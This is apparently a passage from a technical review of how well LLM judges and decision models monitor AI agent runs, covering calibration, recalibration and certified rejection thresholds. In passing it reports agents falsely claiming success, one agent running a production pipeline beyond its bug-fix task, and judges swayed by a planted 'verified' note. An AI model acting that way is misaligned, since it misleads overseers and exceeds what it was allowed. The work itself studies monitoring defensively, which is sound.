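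Such clustering also hurts the ranking, because runs with the same score can't be put in order. In Naagarajan and Streif's study, a judge scored 640 of 660 runs at 100, so a team with time to review 50 runs would have had to choose almost at random. A coarser scale can help a little. In Dai and Wang's test, every model's confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale, perhaps because the models choose round numbers less often on the coarser scale.

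The test closest to agent monitoring is in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Three models attempted 100 programming tasks, then the same models reviewed the finished patches and estimated the chance that each was correct. As reviewers, they could read the code but couldn't run it.

| Reviewer | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate | AUROC |
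|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

All three models were far too optimistic, and none was much better than chance at ranking good patches above bad ones. Gemini's estimates clustered near 100% for both good and bad patches. The estimates were too high for every pairing of judge and author, so favoritism toward their own work doesn't explain the optimism. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

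Some results on agent tasks are better. *RubricRefine* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.115 for GPT-4.1, which scored 240 attempts at tool-use tasks against a rubric. Kaddour and colleagues found an ECE of 0.42 for GPT-5.2 Codex.

### Prompting for more doubt

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell by 11 or 12 points for good and bad patches alike, so the new prompt lowered its estimates without improving its ability to tell the two apart. Claude's fell by 16 points on bad patches and 8 on good ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Claude seems to have become better at telling good patches from bad, but with 100 tasks the improvement could be due to chance.

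Warning a judge about overconfidence can have a similar effect. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, had ten commercial models decide whether texts were faithful to their sources. In one version of the prompt, Hsiao told the judge that it had been consistently overconfident in the past and asked it to argue both sides before deciding. Calibration error fell for every model, and the range across models dropped from 8–18% to 3–14%. The warning accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and arguing both sides on its own hardly changed the error.

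This came with a loss of 1.8 points in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and false cases) for older models and a gain of 0.7 points for newer ones. A warning about overconfidence could make an underconfident judge worse, so a team should check whether its judge is overconfident before adding one. Hsiao left out tasks with checkable answers, which include many agent tasks.

### The probability of the verdict token

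A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from a probability distribution, and some providers return those probabilities. Suppose the prompt asks whether the run failed and allows only "yes" or "no". If $x$ is all the text that precedes the verdict, the failure score is

$$p_{\text{fail}} = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid x)}{P(\text{yes} \mid x) + P(\text{no} \mid x)}$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "yes" and 0.20 to "no", the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Dividing by the sum leaves out the probability assigned to other words.

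The probability of "yes" measures how likely the judge is to write that word next, which isn't the same as how likely the run is to have failed. If the judge has already written that the agent never cancelled the booking, "yes" is almost certain to follow, even if that conclusion is wrong. Asking for the verdict before the reasoning avoids this, but the probability then comes from a judgement made without written reasoning.

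In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write its analysis and verdict in JSON, a structured format common in automatic evaluation. On three public datasets, at least 99.4% of the verdict tokens had a probability above 0.999. The AUROC for using this probability to separate the judge's correct verdicts from its incorrect ones was 0.37 on summaries and 0.52 and 0.51 on two sets of factual claims. Token probabilities did much better on some of their employer's checks, reaching 0.91 on whether a text contained any attribution.

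*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) describes a similar problem in judges of search results. Their token probabilities showed an average confidence above 95% in both right and wrong yes-or-no verdicts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared token probabilities with probabilities the judge wrote out, using 490 pairs of answers, and found the written ones better calibrated. Where token probabilities gave the first answer an average 98% chance of being better, it was better in 61% of pairs. In the group with the highest written probabilities, the judge gave the first answer an average 88% chance, and it was better in 76% of pairs. Averaged over five groups, the gap between predicted and observed rates was 27 percentage points for token probabilities and 12 for written ones.

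The written number can also be combined with token probabilities. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) averages over the possible digits at each position, weighting each by its token probability. Suppose a model writes 85 but gives the first digit a 70% chance of being 8 and a 30% chance of being 9. If the second digit is certain, the weighted confidence is 88. This breaks ties, and in classification tests it raised AUROC by 0.9 points over the plain written number and 4.7 points over ordinary token probabilities.

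Many of the strongest models don't provide token probabilities. According to Hsiao, Anthropic has never returned them for Claude, and Google withdrew them starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI returns them for GPT-5.4 only in some configurations, and Qi and colleagues note that reasoning must be turned off to get them.

### The share of votes

The third method works with any model. A team runs the same judge $n$ times with random sampling, counts the $k$ verdicts of "failed", and uses $k/n$ as the probability of failure. With five votes, the only possible values are multiples of 20%. If the judge's underlying chance of voting "failed" is $q$, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. At $q = 0.5$, the standard error is about 22 percentage points with five votes and 10 percentage points with 25 votes.

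Even with unlimited votes, $k/n$ would only measure how consistently the judge gives the same verdict. Im's judge almost always repeated its verdict but often disagreed with the benchmark, so its vote shares would be close to 0 or 1, and many would favor the wrong verdict.

A single call may provide some of the same information as repeated sampling. Qi and colleagues looked for signs that a judge's reasoning contradicts its verdict, such as intermediate conclusions that point the other way or quotations that don't appear in the source. They used these signs to estimate the probability that a verdict was correct, with a logistic regression trained on verdicts of known correctness. On matching samples, its AUROC was 0.67 for summaries and 0.74 for factual claims, compared with 0.65 and 0.58 for agreement among five sampled answers. The method suits judges that check claims one by one, but Qi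 and colleagues didn't test it on agent runs.

### Models trained to return probabilities

A decision model reads a text and a question (yes or no, multiple choice, or a score) and returns a probability for each possible answer in one pass, without writing any text. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared 14 of these models with four generative judges, which wrote a verdict and a probability. In the calibration test, they judged which of two responses was better.

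The four best-calibrated decision models had ECEs of 0.019 to 0.031, while the generative judges ranged from 0.038 to 0.087. Here are some of the results, with Brier scores (lower is better):

| Judge | Type | ECE | Brier score | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 0.019 | 0.119 | 4,864 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | Decision | 0.038 | 0.126 | 4,864 |
| Clef | Decision | 0.132 | 0.179 | 4,864 |
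| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 0.056 | 0.160 | 4,822 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | Generative | 0.075 | 0.103 | 4,846 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | Generative | 0.038 | 0.068 | 1,538 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | Generative | 0.087 | 0.061 | 1,536 |

Decision models aren't necessarily well calibrated. Clef, which is one, had a higher ECE than any of the generative judges. The two reasoning judges covered only two of the four benchmarks in the pool, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Jev's. Jev was better calibrated than Haiku and GPT-5.6 without reasoning, which both judged nearly the same items as Jev.

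Opus had the highest ECE of the generative judges, but it also had the lowest Brier score because it chose correctly on about 93% of its items. If it had been completely certain every time, its ECE would have been about 0.07, which is the most that overconfidence alone can produce. Its ECE was 0.087, so it must have been underconfident on at least part of the scale. Telling it to be more doubtful could make its probabilities worse.

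### The test on agent runs

Subramanian also gave the judges 292 web-agent runs from AgentRewardBench, the expert-labelled benchmark by Lù and colleagues. Each judge saw the goal, the agent's actions, its shortened reasoning and part of the final page as text. About 32% of the runs had succeeded. Success is the positive class in this table, and a run counts as approved if the judge gives it at least a 50% chance:

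| Judge | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 87.5% | 53.3% | 0.895 |
| Kev-4B | 65.3% | 88.0% | 0.887 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 77.4% | 70.7% | 0.921 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 0.874 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 0.918 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 0.933 |

Jev's 87.5% is the share of the runs it approved that had succeeded, which doesn't measure how well it catches failures. The percentages fit a set of 92 successes and 200 failures, from which Jev approved 49 successes and 7 failures. It therefore flagged 193 of the 200 failures, about 96%, but also 43 of the 92 successes, about 47%. A company that used Jev as a monitor would let few failures through but would send nearly half of its good runs to a reviewer.

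Kev-4B, a small open decision model, ranks runs almost as well as Jev but makes the opposite kind of error. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged only 12% of the successes but missed 43 of the 200 failures. The difference comes mostly from where 0.5 falls among each model's scores, so a team should choose its threshold using labelled runs instead of defaulting to 0.5.

Neither row shows whether the probabilities were calibrated. Of the runs that Jev approved, 87.5% had succeeded, compared with 18% of those it rejected. Jev was at least roughly calibrated if the average probability of success it gave each group was close to that group's actual success rate. Subramanian gives no average probabilities, ECE or Brier scores for the runs, so it is unknown whether the low calibration errors on pairs of responses extend to agent runs.

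A related experiment shows how a threshold can fail on new cases. Subramanian let Jev judge pairs of responses and passed the ones it was least sure about to Opus. On one instruction-following benchmark, Opus judged only 10% of the items, and accuracy was 90.7%, compared with 91.7% for Opus alone. On another benchmark, RewardBench 2, the threshold came from a sample that happened to be too easy, so Jev passed nothing to Opus, and accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 90.5% for Opus alone.

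Decision models also differ in how easily text in the response they are judging can sway them. Subramanian added a note to the worse response saying that someone had verified the response. The note reversed 23% of the correct verdicts from Jev, 49% from Mercury-Decide (another decision model) and none from DReX-Max. Agents often make a similar claim in their closing messages, so a company should test a decision model for this weakness before relying on it.

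### Severity scores for coding agents

*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety lab Apollo Research, uses a broader meaning of calibration. Sixteen models scored 2,904 coding-agent runs from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic harm). A model had edited real coding sessions to insert five kinds of problems: exposed passwords and keys, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions and broader security faults. Each judge was told which kind to look for, but not what had been inserted or where.

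The lab compared the scores with reference severities in two ways. Spearman's rank correlation measures whether the judge puts runs in the right order, and mean absolute error is the average distance from the reference score. A judge that scored every run exactly two points too low would have a perfect rank correlation and a mean absolute error of 2. Neither measure tests whether stated probabilities of failure are calibrated, since a severity of 7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of failure.

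Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rank correlation of any single judge, 0.90, and its scores were off by about 0.9 points on average. Claude models tended to identify violations but excuse them, especially in internal development work. Gemini 2.5 Flash was much harsher and often scored violations as if they were emergencies in a live system. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave higher scores than most other judges, but their scores were still at or below the reference on average.

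In one run, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran the full production pipeline, making changes that were hard to undo. The reference severity was 8, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2, Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. In another run, an agent saved a website token that is public by design. The reference severity was 2, but Opus 4.8 gave it 3 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. If scores of 7 and above triggered an alert, GPT-5.5 would correctly flag the first run and wrongly flag the second, while Opus 4.8 would flag neither. A company that replaced one judge with the other would have to choose a new threshold.

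All these results measure agreement with other language models. The reference severities came from a pipeline in which several models, told which problem had been inserted, scored, reviewed and corrected each case. Apollo Research adjusted the pipeline until its scores matched the staff's judgment in 99 of the 100 cases they checked by hand. This agreement is reassuring, but a judge that makes the same mistakes as the pipeline would still look better than it is.

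### Averaging different judges

A judge's error on one run can be written as $b + e$, where $b$ is the same on every call and $e$ varies at random. Averaging $n$ calls to the same judge divides the typical size of $e$ by $\sqrt{n}$ but does not change $b$. A second judge may have a different $b$, so averaging a lenient judge with a harsh one can partly cancel their errors.

Apollo Research found that averaging different models consistently worked better than asking one model several times, and that the largest models gained little from repetition. Two cheap models together often did better than one expensive model. The cheap pair Apollo suggested, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano, cost about 4 cents per run, compared with 42 cents for Opus 4.8.

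Averaging helps less when judges make the same mistakes. If two judges have equally large errors with a correlation of $r$, the typical error of their average is smaller than that of either judge by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

Unrelated errors ($r = 0$) would therefore shrink by 29%. Among Claude models, the correlation was as high as 0.78, which allows a reduction of only 6%. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had a correlation of 0.76, while the Gemini models' errors were not as strongly correlated with each other. Errors in the reference scores could account for some of these correlations, because a wrong reference makes every judge appear to err in the same direction.

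The best combinations all used models from different companies, but their advantage was modest. Adding GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to Opus 4.8 raised the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.92. The lowest average error for any group of three was 0.82 points. Apollo Research chose and scored these groups on the same runs, so the gains on new runs would probably be smaller. The reference pipeline also combined several models, which may favor averages over single judges.

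Combining a decision model with generative judges doesn't remove shared errors, so their agreement can look like strong confirmation of a wrong answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 12 mistakes that the decision model Jev made with confidence between 0.89 and 0.95 on one dataset. Three generative judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 33 of 36 verdicts, when about 18 would be expected if their errors were independent.

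### Recalibrating with labelled runs

Recalibration learns from labelled runs how often each score has really meant failure. The three common methods differ in how flexible the correction is.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. It first converts a score $s$ to log-odds, $\text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and then computes

$$p = \sigma\big(a \, \text{logit}(s) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

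The fit picks the $a$ and $b$ that make the known outcomes most probable. An $a$ below 1 pulls extreme scores toward the middle, and $b$ moves all scores up or down. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports $a = 0.25$ and $b = -0.45$ for questions with at least eleven options, where the median stated confidence was 0.999. These values turn 0.999 into 0.78 and 0.90 into 0.52.

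Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number, $T$. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) made a small trained judge almost perfectly calibrated with a $T$ of 1.75, which turns a score of 0.95 into 0.84 and leaves 0.50 unchanged. For a yes-or-no judge, this is Platt scaling with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. It can correct scores that are too extreme, but it can't correct a judge that is too optimistic throughout, because no positive temperature can move a score from above 50% to below it. For example, GPT-5.2 Codex gave patches an average 73% chance of being correct when 35% were.

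Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting set of steps that never go down as the score rises, without assuming any particular curve. Suppose five labelled runs have failure scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and their outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means the run failed. The outcomes drop between the second and third runs, so the method replaces both with their average, and the corrected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. With so few runs, it treats a score of 0.6 as certain failure based on one run. Platt scaling is usually safer for small samples, but isotonic regression can fit unusual patterns when there are many labelled runs.

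A team has to test the correction on runs it didn't use for fitting. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) splits 201 τ²-bench runs in half, keeping all steps of a run together, and corrects each half with a curve fitted to the other. If a benchmark includes several attempts at the same task, those should stay together too, for the same reason as when training a text classifier.

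### Why recalibration doesn't improve the ranking

Applying a strictly increasing transformation to the scores does not change AUROC. When a failed run is paired with a successful one, AUROC depends only on which scores higher. If the failed run scores 0.8 and the successful one 0.6, the failed run still scores higher after the transformation. *EarlyEval* (2026), which applies Platt scaling to predictions about agent runs, makes the same point.

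Isotonic regression is a slight exception because it can create ties, though it never moves a failed run above a successful one that had outscored it. In the example with five runs, one successful run scored above one failed run, and the correction gave both 0.5. AUROC counts a tie as half a correctly ordered pair, so it rose from 0.83 to 0.92. But the correction was fitted to those same outcomes, and on new runs it can also tie a pair that was in the right order.

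Reversing the order of a judge's scores can raise an AUROC that is below 0.5. Qi and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.32 to 0.49 for the token probabilities of three Qwen judges, which tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Reversing the scores would change 0.32 into 0.68, but a team would first need good evidence that the same pattern holds for its own runs.

Kaddour and colleagues report that Platt scaling reduced the GPT code-patch reviewer's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01 and left its AUROC at 0.58. If the scores of good and bad patches follow bell curves of equal width, about two thirds of the corrected probabilities would lie between 29% and 42%. These probabilities are well calibrated but barely more informative than the overall success rate of 35%, and none would be high enough for a company to accept a patch without review.

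An ECE of 0.01 is also lower than one should expect on another 100 tasks. Even if a scorer gave every patch the correct probability of 35%, the observed share would typically differ from 35% by about four points by chance. The ECE is presumably this low because Kaddour and colleagues fitted the correction to the same tasks they measured it on.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested how recalibration affects decisions. Their system used a confidence score to choose whether an agent in simulated household tasks should continue, hand over to an expert or stop. Platt scaling cut the score's ECE from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions. They had set the decision thresholds by searching over data, so rescaling the scores made no difference. Calibration still matters for a rule that uses a fixed probability, such as the 2% limit for releasing refunds.

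### Correcting for a different failure rate

Probabilities that are calibrated on a benchmark are too high in a service where failures are rarer, but a simple formula can correct them. For example, a judge might be well calibrated on a benchmark where half of the runs failed, so that 70% of the runs it scored 0.70 failed, and then be used in a service where only 5% of runs fail.

Suppose that in a test set of 500 failed and 500 successful runs, 100 runs score 0.70, and 70 of these are failures and 30 are successes. Then 14% of all failures and 6% of all successes get this score. If the same shares apply to 1,000 runs from the service, with 50 failures and 950 successes, 7 failures and 57 successes score 0.70. The chance that a run with this score failed is then 7 out of 64, or about 11%.

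In general, if $\pi$ is the old failure rate and $\pi'$ the new one, the corrected probability $p'$ follows from the odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

For a score of 0.70, the old odds are 2.33. Multiplying by $0.05/0.95$ gives 0.123, and $0.123/1.123$ is 0.11. Other scores change as follows:

| Score where 50% of runs fail | Probability where 5% fail |
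|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.70 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 32% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 84% |

After the correction, a failure is more likely than not only if the judge's original score was above 0.95. This is a problem for judges that rely on a few round numbers, because the small step from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the corrected probability from 50% to about 84%. The ranking stays the same, since the correction only subtracts a constant from the log-odds.

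The company also has to know its own failure rate. If it labels 200 random runs and finds 10 failures, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. A score of 0.70 would then mean a chance of failure between about 6% and 19%. That range is too wide for a rule that releases refunds when the risk of failure is below a fixed level.

The calculation also assumes that the distribution of scores among failures, and among successes, has not changed. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) treats this as one hypothesis to test, because changes other than the failure rate can also make probabilities wrong. There is good reason to doubt this assumption for agents, because in Advani's data the share of failures that were false successes varied widely between agents, and judges gave false successes lower failure scores than honest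 failures.

Suppose the company switches to an agent that more often claims success when it has failed, so that only 7% of failures score 0.70 instead of 14%. If the failure rate stays at 5%, a score of 0.70 now means a 6% chance of failure, and many of the failures that would have scored 0.70 before now have scores that look safe. The base-rate formula would still give 11%. To find the error, the company would have to label runs by the new agent and fit the calibration again.

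## Does training a judge on labelled runs beat prompting a stronger model?

Training helps most on customer-service runs. There, a small judge trained on labelled τ²-bench runs separated new failures from successes clearly better than two much larger models that were only prompted. On web runs, the best prompted model did about as well as the trained judge. On code repair, the benefit of training seems to depend on how much data the judge learns from and how much of each run it can read.

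### Seven sets of runs

The main evidence comes from Gan and colleagues, who assembled seven sets of agent runs. The largest has 6,400 τ²-bench conversations on 421 tasks. Another is the set of expert-labelled web runs from AgentRewardBench. They generated two more themselves on MiniWoB++, a collection of very simple web tasks, using small agents for one and frontier agents for the other. The remaining three cover command-line work and two kinds of code repair.

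They split each set by task, keeping all attempts at a task in the same part. In most sets, 40% of the tasks went to supervised training, 30% to reinforcement learning, 15% to calibration and 15% to the final test. They didn't hold out any agents, so the judge could still learn patterns specific to agents that also appeared in the test.

The judge is Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. It is prompted to act as a skeptical auditor and not to treat the agent's own claims of success as evidence. It answers SUCCESS or FAIL, and its score comes from the token probabilities of the two words. A low score means the run probably failed.

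Training had two stages. In supervised training, the judge went through the labelled runs once and learned to produce the correct word. In reinforcement learning, it gave eight verdicts on each run and received a reward for each:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict is correct} \\ -\lambda & \text{if it passes a failed run} \\ -\mu & \text{if it rejects a successful run} \end{cases}$$

Training then made the verdicts with higher rewards more likely. Gan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, tried 1, 3 and 5 for $\mu$, and used the calibration tasks to choose among them. Raising $\mu$ trains the judge to reject fewer good runs.

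These are the AUROCs on the test tasks:

| Runs | Test runs (tasks) | Succeeded | Untrained | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 1,280 (84) | 48% | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.903 |
| Web, expert labels | 200 (68) | 26% | 0.897 | 0.925 | 0.922 |
| Simple web tasks, small agents | 512 (32) | 16% | 0.983 | 0.976 | 0.977 |
| Simple web tasks, frontier agents | 256 (32) | 26% | 0.983 | 0.991 | 0.994 |
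| Terminal | 520 (13) | 34% | 0.864 | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| Code repair | 899 (382) | 45% | 0.531 | 0.645 | 0.530 |
| Code repair, several programming languages | 21 (7) | 24% | 0.913 | 0.800 | – |

The 0.10 gain on customer service is the only large one that survived both stages. It is unlikely to be due to chance, because each of the two AUROCs has a standard error of roughly 0.03 or less, even after allowing for the similarity of attempts at the same task.

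The web gain of 0.028 is less certain. Gan and colleagues had 200 test runs, and when Subramanian compared judges on 292 runs from the same benchmark, a difference of 0.032 was only just distinguishable from zero. The untrained judge was already almost perfect on the simple web tasks. The smallest set has only five successful runs, so its drop from 0.913 to 0.800 means very little.

Reinforcement learning after supervised training gave almost no further improvement, and on code repair it eliminated the earlier gain. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the effect of changing the random seed is unknown.

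### Against frontier models

Gan and colleagues gave the web runs to four commercial models and the customer-service runs to two of them. Some models wrote out their reasoning and then gave a probability of success from 0 to 100. Others gave a one-word verdict several times, and the score was the share of SUCCESS votes. For GPT-4o, the score was the probability of the verdict token, as for the trained judge.

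| Judge | Score | Web AUROC | Customer-service AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning, then a probability | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reasoning, then a probability | 0.905 | 0.847 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Share of 10 votes | 0.686 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning, then a probability | 0.753 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Share of 5 votes | 0.680 | – |
| GPT-4o | Token probability | 0.753 | – |
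| Trained 4B judge | Token probability | 0.922 | 0.903 |

On web runs, the trained judge, GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5 score too closely to rank with 200 runs. In Subramanian's tests on the same benchmark, the best prompted judges and one general-purpose decision model also scored between 0.92 and 0.93, so a team can reach this level without training a judge on its own web runs.

In customer service, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than the 4B model had done before training. It gave a usable answer on 1,194 of the 1,280 runs. Sonnet 5 did better, but its score of 0.847 covers only 741 runs, because its other answers didn't contain a readable probability. If those answers tended to come from the harder conversations, the score is too high.

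The comparison may also be unfair to the frontier judges. Gan and colleagues cut the middle out of long runs, and the frontier judges appear to have read the same shortened text as the small judge. If so, their ability to follow a long transcript would have helped them little.

The trained judge is much cheaper to run. It reads each run once and writes a single word, and one GPU can handle about ten runs per second. The strongest frontier judge writes about a thousand tokens of reasoning per run, and Gan and colleagues estimate that it costs roughly 100 times as much. Training and evaluating the small judge on one set takes one to three GPU-hours.

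Labels could easily cost more than computing. Supervised training used 2,600 labelled customer-service runs. τ²-bench labels them automatically, but a company whose systems can't check the outcome would need people to read them. Gan and colleagues estimate that reviewing a run takes six minutes, so reading 2,600 would take 260 hours.

### One model, two ways of scoring

Sonnet 5's AUROC on web runs was 0.905 when it reasoned and stated a probability, and 0.686 when it voted ten times. That gap is larger than any gain from training in the study. If only the second figure had been reported, readers could have concluded that Sonnet 5 was a poor judge.

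Two things changed between the versions. The voting judge didn't write out its reasoning, and its score could take only eleven values. If it nearly always gave the same answer ten times, its score was in effect a yes or no. The AUROC of a yes-or-no verdict is the average of the share of successes approved and the share of failures rejected:

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{approve} \mid \text{success}) + P(\text{reject} \mid \text{failure})\big)$$

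In Subramanian's results, Claude Opus 5.5 approved about 54% of the successful web runs and rejected about 97% of the failed ones at a threshold of 50%. Those verdicts have an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.933 for the probabilities behind them. Losing the fine differences between scores could therefore explain most of Sonnet 5's drop, although Gan and colleagues didn't test this effect separately from that of the missing reasoning.

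The tools around a judge can also affect its accuracy. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for judges of long computer-use tasks, reports that GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy rose from 68.6% with a direct prompt to 80.9% inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The benefit differed between models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 76.0% inside Claude Code, and the best open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, reached 70.4% in a similar tool. A fair comparison with a trained judge should use the frontier model's best set-up, but few studies try more than one or two.

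### How the rejection guarantee works

AUROC doesn't measure how many runs a company can leave to the judge. In Gan and colleagues' scheme, the judge rejects every run that scores below a threshold, and people review the rest. The company sets a limit, such as 10%, on the share of rejected runs that had succeeded. It then looks for the threshold that rejects the most runs while keeping that share within the limit, with 95% confidence.

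The usual way to get that confidence is to count the errors on labelled runs and compute an upper limit as if the runs were independent. They aren't, because a booking with contradictory requirements will defeat most agents. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of attempts at one task and each task has $m$ attempts, the number of runs overstates the amount of information by a factor of

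$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The terminal set has 40 attempts per task and a correlation of 0.43, so the factor is about 18. Its 520 test runs therefore provide about as much information as 30 independent runs.

Gan and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole tasks:

1. Take the labelled calibration runs and pick 40 candidate thresholds, spread from low to high scores.
2. Draw tasks at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many tasks as the original. Some tasks appear twice and others not at all, and each one brings all its attempts with it.
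3. For every threshold, compute the share of rejected runs in this sample that had succeeded. Repeat with many new samples.
4. Keep a threshold only if its error share exceeds 10% in no more than one sample in 800. Use the remaining threshold that rejects the most runs.

The limit of one in 800 is the allowed 5% risk divided by 40. Testing 40 thresholds gives 40 chances for a bad one to pass by luck, so each has to meet a stricter standard.

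In simulations with known error rates, the procedure violated its guarantee in at most 1% of trials, even with only 20 tasks. The evidence that the simpler method fails is weaker. Gan and colleagues couldn't make it fail in simulation. Their real example is the set of simple web tasks with small agents, where the method approved rejecting 98% of runs under a 20% error budget. When they resampled the tasks, the error share exceeded the budget 17.5% of the time. Only 16% of the runs in that set had succeeded, so rejecting every run, which is close to what the method approved, would have stayed within the budget on average.

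With a 10% budget, the trained judge could reject 29.7% of customer-service runs and 58.5% of web runs. GPT-5.6 Sol could reject 70.4% of web runs and Sonnet 5 could reject 49.7%, but neither could reject any customer-service runs. The other frontier set-ups, which Gan and colleagues tried only on web runs, could reject none. Recalibration can't improve these results, because the procedure uses only the order of the scores.

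Sonnet 5 can't safely reject a single customer-service run, despite its AUROC of 0.847. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, but this guarantee depends on the runs at the very bottom. If a judge gives very low scores to even a small group of good runs, they end up there and use up the budget. Subramanian found a similar problem at the top of the ranking. On web runs, the small decision model Kev-4B had an AUROC of 0.887, not far below the 0.918 of GPT-5.6 with reasoning. But when Subramanian raised Kev-4B's threshold until its approvals were as reliable as GPT-5.6's, Kev-4B found only 29% of the successful runs, compared with 65% for GPT-5.6.

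### Limits of the guarantee

The coverage figures are probably too high for planning. A company would have only its calibration tasks when it chose a threshold, and with those alone the trained judge could reject about 15% of customer-service runs and 54% of web runs. The headline web figures are identical to those Gan and colleagues list for thresholds fitted to the test scores, so they seem to show how many runs the judge could have rejected if the threshold had been chosen on the test set. Thresholds chosen on the calibration tasks did keep wrong rejections far below the 10% limit on new tasks. Only 1.2% of the rejected customer-service runs and 2.7% of the rejected web runs had succeeded.

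Some reported improvements are also tiny. Reinforcement learning raised coverage on customer service from 29.3% to 29.7%, which is five runs out of 1,280.

The guarantee almost always covers rejections and not approvals. With a 10% budget, the judge couldn't safely approve runs in any of the seven sets. With a 20% budget, it could approve some only on customer service, where the limit was 27%. Guaranteed rejections are less useful than guaranteed approvals to a company worried about false success, because they ensure that few of the rejected runs were good but don't limit the failures among the other runs. At 29.7% coverage and at most 10% errors, the judge rejects between 51% and 57% of the failed customer-service runs and leaves the other failures for human review.

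It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Suppose 10% of rejected runs are good when 52% of all runs fail, as in the τ²-bench set. If the failure rate falls to 5% and the judge otherwise behaves the same, about 70% of the runs it rejects will be good.

The guarantee could fail for a new agent even if the failure rate stays the same. Li had GPT-6 Sol judge conversations by two agents on the same τ-bench tasks. The judge recognized Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successes 22.8 percentage points less often than GPT-4o's. This was partly because Claude often wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which the policy forbids but the benchmark doesn't check. A rejection threshold set on GPT-4o's runs would have rejected many more of Claude's successful runs than of GPT-4o's.

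### Predicting how much a judge can take over

Gan and colleagues found that two numbers predict the certified coverage quite well before any training. One is the share of runs that succeed, $\pi$, and the other is the untrained judge's AUROC, $A_0$:

$$\text{coverage} \approx 1.08\,(1-\pi)(2A_0-1) - 0.05$$

The factor $1-\pi$ is the share of failed runs, which is what a judge has available to reject. The factor $2A_0-1$ turns AUROC into a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1. On customer service, 52% of runs failed and the untrained judge had an AUROC of 0.798, so

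$$1.08 \times 0.52 \times 0.596 - 0.05 \approx 0.285$$

The trained judge's certified coverage was 0.297. For the expert-labelled web runs, the formula gives 0.585, exactly the certified figure. For code repair, the formula gives slightly less than zero, and the judge indeed could not reject anything.

When Gan and colleagues left out each set in turn and predicted its coverage from the other six, the formula explained 96% of the variation. But there are only seven sets, and two of them have just 7 and 13 test tasks. Neither number in the formula depends on the training, so the formula provides little evidence about what training adds.

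A company can use the formula to quickly estimate how many runs a judge could reject. If only 5% of runs fail, even a perfect judge with a 10% error budget can reject at most 5.6% of all runs, and the formula predicts that a judge with an AUROC of 0.8 can reject none. The large savings in this study depend on agents that fail often.

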